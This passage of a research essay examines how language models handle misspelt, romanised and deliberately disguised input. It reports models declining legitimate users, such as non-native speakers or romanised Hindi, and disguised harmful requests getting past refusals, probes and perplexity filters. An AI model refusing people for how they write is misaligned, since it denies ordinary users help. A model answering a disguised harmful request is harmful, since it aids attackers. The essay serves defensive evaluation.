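Different people wrote the messages in each script, so the script may not explain the whole gap. Khullar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o put the same 453 health prompts into both scripts. Romanisation lowered the average F1 score by 5.4 points, which suggests that the script itself matters. That test had no "insufficient information" label, so it did not directly measure how often models decline.

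Script substitution by sound produces text much like this. A developer who respells English queries in Cyrillic and labels them "decline" could teach a model to treat words in the wrong alphabet as unintelligible. The model might then decline romanised Hindi, Arabic or Greek, though none of the studies tests this. That would matter to many people. Writers of romanised Arabic surveyed for *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) said they used it because it was faster to type, because software supported Arabic poorly and, in some cases, because they couldn't read Arabic script. Romanised Arabic also has no standard spelling, and recent models still do worse on romanised text. In *When Similar Means Different* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy at identifying related Arabic and Hebrew words fell by 20 points when the words were in Latin letters. The test used single words without context, so the drop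 may overstate the problem for whole queries.

The studies disagree about how much second-language phrasing lowers a model's accuracy. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite test questions to imitate beginners' English. GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the original MMLU questions correctly, and between 68.8% and 73.7% of the rewritten ones, depending on the imagined writer's first language. Severe typing errors alone lowered its score only to 80.8%. But *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that spelling errors did the most harm, while phrasing typical of second-language speakers had no significant effect. One possible reason is that a translation request is easy to recognise in any phrasing, while an exam question can depend on one exact word. The rewriting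 program may also have removed details that the questions needed. These comparisons don't measure how often a model declined.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models that are now old, counting how often they declined well-formed multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus declined almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase. The questions were the same each time, so a model can decline because of who seems to be asking. It is unknown whether misspellings alone would give the same impression of the user.

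People with dyslexia also risk getting a wrong answer instead of a decline. Price and Wu (2025) tested four commercial translation systems on imitated and real dyslexic writing, and found bias especially when a misspelling was itself a real word. A passenger might, for example, write "form Leeds" instead of "from Leeds". Short queries leave less context for repairing such errors. *Why textual search interfaces fail*, a study of 20 dyslexic and 20 other users of a library catalogue, found that decoding skill was related to query length and spelling errors, and recommended that search systems tolerate errors in short queries.

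Speech recognition can cut a query short before the model receives it. Voice assistants often treat a pause as the end of a request, which is a problem for people who stutter. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports that changing the threshold for ending a recording substantially reduced these truncations. A model trained on truncated queries might correctly decline "When does the", but the speaker would then have to repeat the sentence to a system that could cut it off again, so fixing the recogniser is better here than improving the model's declines.

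### Confirming, asking or repairing

A flat decline often makes the most work for the user, who has to write the whole query again. When the assistant has some idea of what the query means, it has three options that take the user less effort.

The assistant can restate the query and wait for confirmation, as in "Do you want the last train to Leeds tonight?" This suits a query that has one likely meaning but would have serious consequences if misread. The user only has to type "yes", which helps anyone who finds writing difficult. But if the assistant asks for confirmation of every misspelt query, people may start agreeing without reading.

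When only one detail is in doubt, such as whether the shuffled query is about trains to or from Leeds, asking one question about it is better than guessing and asking the user to confirm. A wrong guess would require a second exchange.

The third option is to repair the query and answer at once. The user loses nothing if the repair is right, and the results for o3-mini and QwQ-32B suggest that it usually will be when the noise is light. The reply should show how the assistant read the query, as in "The last train to Leeds tonight leaves at 23:10", so the user can spot a mistake.

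Let *p* be the chance that the model has read the query correctly, *W* the cost of a wrong answer and *Q* the cost of a question that would settle the meaning. Answering at once has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, so asking is better when

1 − *p* > *Q*/*W*.

Suppose a clarifying question takes the passenger 10 seconds to answer. If a wrong answer means missing the last train and waiting two hours for a lift, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds 10/7,200, or about 0.14%. If the passenger wants to know which platform has a café, and a wrong answer means a two-minute walk, the threshold is about 8%. Asking has less advantage if the passenger will spot a wrong answer immediately, because *W* is then hardly more than the time it takes to type a correction.

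Delay can be harmful. A woman who reports heavy bleeding in pregnancy in badly spelt Hindi shouldn't have to answer a question about spelling before the service treats her message as urgent. Khullar and colleagues instructed both the annotators and the models to choose "emergency" when in doubt between that label and "insufficient information".

Their experiments also show a way to combine repair with declining. They accepted the model's first label unless it was "insufficient information", in which case the model converted the message to native script, corrected it and tried again. For romanised messages, this raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 75.9% to 82.5%, and the share of emergencies it caught from 64.3% to 69.3%. Repairing every message raised the F1 score to only 77.7% and lowered the share of emergencies caught to 51.7%. Selective repair required processing only 24% of the messages a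 second time.

The railway assistant could use the same method on its 585 intended declines. Suppose a second reading let it answer 80% of the 495 readable queries but also led it to answer 10% of the 90 garbled ones. It would then decline 99 readable queries and 81 garbled ones, so 45% of its declines would be right instead of 15%. It would also answer nine more garbled queries, which may be too many if the answers send people to the wrong train. For those queries, the assistant could ask for confirmation instead of answering.

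Declining outright is still the best response to "the leave, which?", since any guess would be arbitrary. But asking the passenger to retype helps only if the second attempt is likely to be clearer. It probably will be if the passenger mistyped, but someone who always writes Hindi in Latin letters will send the same kind of text again. If a second message arrives in the same style, the assistant should try to repair it or offer another way to ask, such as a list of stations.

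## Input disguised on purpose

A passenger who types badly wants the railway assistant to understand the message. Someone who disguises a harmful request also wants the model to understand it, but hopes the disguise will get it past a filter or keep the model from refusing. Both messages may look like gibberish to a person, so a developer might hope that a model trained to decline randomly corrupted text would also decline disguised requests.

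### Lost meaning and hidden meaning

Heavy random damage destroys meaning, so nobody can recover the destination from "the leave, which?" A disguise has to preserve the meaning, because the attacker wants a useful answer. It succeeds when the model can read the text but the filter can't.

A model that has learned to decline only what it cannot read has no reason to decline a disguise it can read. If the model can read the disguises that matter most, the training gives no protection against them. A model that has learned to recognise signs of damage, such as words broken into rare tokens, might decline many disguises because they leave similar signs. This shortcut would be useful against crude attacks, but the model might decline romanised Hindi for the same reason. None of the studies cited here trains a model on random damage and tests it on disguised requests, so the evidence is indirect.

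Ideally, a model that can decode a disguised request would treat it as if it were in plain text, refusing it only if it is harmful. Programmers often paste encoded strings and error logs into chat windows, so strange-looking input is weak evidence of bad intent.

### Harmless replies from models that misread the request

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to five models, each in plain text and in six altered forms. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Fixed rules classified empty replies and short refusals, and a much larger language model classified the rest. There were four categories:

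- Harmful compliance: the model understood the request and gave practical help.
- Safe response: the model understood the request and gave no such help.
- Comprehension failure: the model misunderstood the request, or called it unintelligible when it wasn't.
- Indeterminate: the reply was empty, broken or otherwise impossible to classify.

The table groups the altered forms by how much they interfered with the models' reading. Figures are percentages of replies.

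| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Two lightest changes | 18.7 | 80.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Moderate change | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Two heavier changes | 2.4 | 61.4 | 35.5 | 0.7 |
| Heaviest change | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 1.3 |

Harmful compliance was lowest under the heaviest change, but safe responses also fell by more than half, and about two thirds of the harmless replies were comprehension failures. Of the 343 replies that were harmful when the requests were in plain text, 299 became comprehension failures under the heaviest change and only 34 became safe responses. Models often said they had decoded the request and then answered a different one. Mistral 7B, for example, responded to one harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce.

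Suppose training on damaged text led Mistral 7B to reply with a request for a clearer query instead of the recipe. The new reply would be better because it wouldn't be presented as an answer. If the text was readable, the reply would still rightly count as a comprehension failure, because the model would not have recognised the query as harmful.

The figures for comprehension failure may be too high. A person checked 29 of these labels from the three hardest forms and confirmed only 19, judging six of the other replies safe and two harmful. The labels may also have missed some failures, because every short refusal counted as safe even though "I can't help with that" doesn't show that the model understood. The models were also small and compressed, which may have made them worse at reading altered text.

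*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar problem with requests and replies in different languages. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. Of their harmless replies, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while another 51.5% either blamed language difficulties or were unusable as answers.

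A model can also refuse without understanding why it should. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that take images as well as text, reports that models refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't understand.

### What changes when models read better

Let *c* be the chance that a model can read a disguised harmful request, and *h* the chance that it helps once it has read it. If it can't give harmful help without reading the request, then

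share of harmful replies = *c* × *h*.

A model that can read 10% of disguised requests and helps with half of those gives harmful replies to 5% of the disguised requests. If the next version can read 90% and still helps with half of those, the figure rises to 45%. To keep it at 5%, the developer would have to reduce the share of readable requests the model helps with from 50% to about 5.6%. If a safety test reports only the 5%, its readers can't tell whether the model refuses reliably or can hardly read the requests.

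Under the two heavier changes in Maddula's tests, Gemma 2 9B misread only 12 of 600 requests and gave harmful help with seven, and nearly all its other replies were safe. Mistral 7B misread 501 and gave harmful help with 61 of the other 99. If it learned to read the 501 it misread and treated them the same way, it would help with most of them. Gemma's results suggest that better reading need not be dangerous if the model also recognises harm in altered text.

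Nawal and colleagues tested models that could fetch a web page containing harmful information before replying. When the requests were in four languages with relatively little text on the web, the share of harmful replies after fetching the page fell from 64.3% to 52.7% in the small models, mainly because those models misunderstood more requests. The share rose from 46.5% to 60.7% in four stronger commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A request in Swahili isn't disguised, but the result shows that a model can understand unfamiliar text well enough to help and still fail to refuse.

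These models are old or small by current standards. Newer ones probably misread fewer disguises, since DeepSeek-Reasoner coped well with fully shuffled text. Developers should therefore not rely on misreading for protection.

Maddula's test had no harmless requests in the same altered forms, which would have shown how well each model could read them. *SpeechJBB* (2026) includes this control for models that take spoken input. When speakers mixed languages, the models' compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, but successful attacks rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Poor comprehension alone would have reduced both, so the models' safety training must also have become less effective.

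A developer could use the same method for disguised text, with pairs of harmless and harmful requests in the same form:

| Harmless request | Harmful request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Refused | The model reads the text and recognises the harm |
| Answered | Answered | The model reads the text but its safety training fails |
| Declined or misread | Declined or misread | The model can't read the text, or rejects its form |

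Only the first result is good evidence of safety. The third may still stop an attack, but that protection could disappear when the developer switches to a model that is better at reading disguised text.

### Declining everything outside one task

A railway company could try to avoid the problem by training its assistant to decline everything except questions about trains. The assistant could then decline a harmful request as off-topic, even if it didn't detect the harm. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested six ways to restrict a model in this way. Their training queries were all intact, so the experiment concerns off-topic requests rather than garbled ones.

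The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction to answer only certain kinds of request. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to all other requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the correct reply from a pair. A probe on the model's internal state was used to determine whether to accept each request.

The fifth method, Circuit Breakers, changes the internal state itself. For permitted tasks, training penalises any change from the original representation. For other tasks, it adds

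max(0, cos(*r*, *r*′))

to the loss, where *r* is the original representation of the request and *r*′ the new one. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the representation of an off-topic request away from the one the model would normally use to answer it. The sixth method applied Circuit Breakers after supervised fine-tuning.

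The table shows results for Mistral 7B with two choices of permitted task. "Unseen" tasks were absent from training. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Language tasks permitted: unseen tasks declined | False declines | Maths and programming permitted: unseen tasks declined | False declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
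| DPO | 54 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 79 | 10 | 96 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 54 | 7 | 64 | 26 |
| Probe | 91 | 19 | 93 | 4 |

Every method except the system prompt declined at least 95% of new requests from the tasks it had been trained to decline. On unseen tasks, fine-tuning declined only 28% or 52% of requests, while the rates for Circuit Breakers and the probe fell much less. The unseen tasks covered only question answering and general requests, so small differences mean little. In other experiments, fine-tuning improved greatly when the training set included more kinds of off-topic request, and Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when such variety is available.

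Circuit Breakers often makes the model repeat the same text over and over, and the scoring program counted this as a rejection. A passenger who asked a train assistant about a bakery, for example, would get gibberish instead of being told that it only handles trains.

Yunis and colleagues also tried seven kinds of adversarial prompt on Mistral 7B. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning did poorly, and DPO was inconsistent. Circuit Breakers and the probe generally did best, although the probe also tended to decline permitted requests. No method came close to stopping all the adversarial prompts. Circuit Breakers may have done better than fine-tuning and DPO because it changed the model's internal state throughout the prompt, while they mainly changed it near the end.

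One attack disguised its text and got past all the methods, but the replies were mostly generic or invalid, so the attacker gained little. As in Maddula's test, the model may not have read the disguised text well enough to give a useful answer, and a more capable model might have given one.

### Detectors that learned surface cues

A developer can catch malicious requests by putting a detector in front of the model instead of training the model itself. Such detectors can learn the style of their training examples, much as a classifier can learn the traces a corruption program leaves in text.

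In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful collections. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, so high scores on those datasets required no understanding of harm.

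Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. Rephrasing these requests raised this to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had been reacting largely to sentence form. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

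When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the language models behind the probes were at least 96% accurate on datasets where the probes had failed. The models could evidently recognise the harm in plain requests, but the probes had not learned to use that ability.

Training on more varied data helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe had an AUROC of 99.6% in ordinary testing and 91.2% when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close the gap. The drop looks much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, partly because Fomin's probes were trained on many more datasets. The two papers also used different measures,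 and a badly placed threshold can ruin accuracy without affecting the AUROC.

A developer should therefore hold out whole sources of examples, as well as whole families of damage or disguise.

### The case for declining unreadable input anyway

A crude defence can be worthwhile if it needs almost no extra computation. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that measures the average number of characters per token, because heavily disguised text breaks into shorter tokens than ordinary English. The system has to split the text into tokens anyway, so the check needs no extra model. On about 120,000 prompts, it separated fully disguised text from ordinary English with more than 99% accuracy. Zychlinski and Kainan, who work at the software company JFrog, tested only five well-known kinds of disguise.

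This filter works whether or not the model can read the text, so it can stop disguised input that a model trained only to decline unintelligible text would answer. It would also keep working if the company switched to a model that was better at reading such input. This is an advantage for a railway assistant, which has little reason to accept encoded messages.

The filter can also decline legitimate messages. It became much less reliable with Chinese and Arabic, and Zychlinski and Kainan had to add a second tokeniser to tell those languages from disguised text. Their main test compared disguised prompts with ordinary English, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle romanised Hindi or badly misspelt queries, which also tend to break into short tokens. Even in English, if disguised messages were rare, a small error rate would mean that most flagged messages were legitimate.

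Filters based on perplexity, which flag improbable text, have a similar weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) predicts that they will work only on attacks that people can't read, and warns that they may also flag code, web addresses and mathematics. Such a filter would therefore cause more false alarms in a coding assistant than in a railway assistant.

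Neither kind of filter can do much about a harmful request written in fluent prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on such attacks, and it flagged none of 3,000 records. The filter's designers intended it for statistically unusual text, so this result doesn't refute their claims. But an attacker whose crude disguises are blocked can switch to ordinary language, and training on damaged text wouldn't help against that either.

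Instead of having the model decline flagged messages immediately, the developer could have it repair them, as in the selective repair of WhatsApp messages, and then apply the usual safety check to both the original and repaired versions. A harmless message in romanised Hindi could then get an answer, and a disguised but readable request would face the same check as a plain one. But a faulty repair could hide the harm in a request, so the developer would need to test this process with matched harmless and harmful requests.
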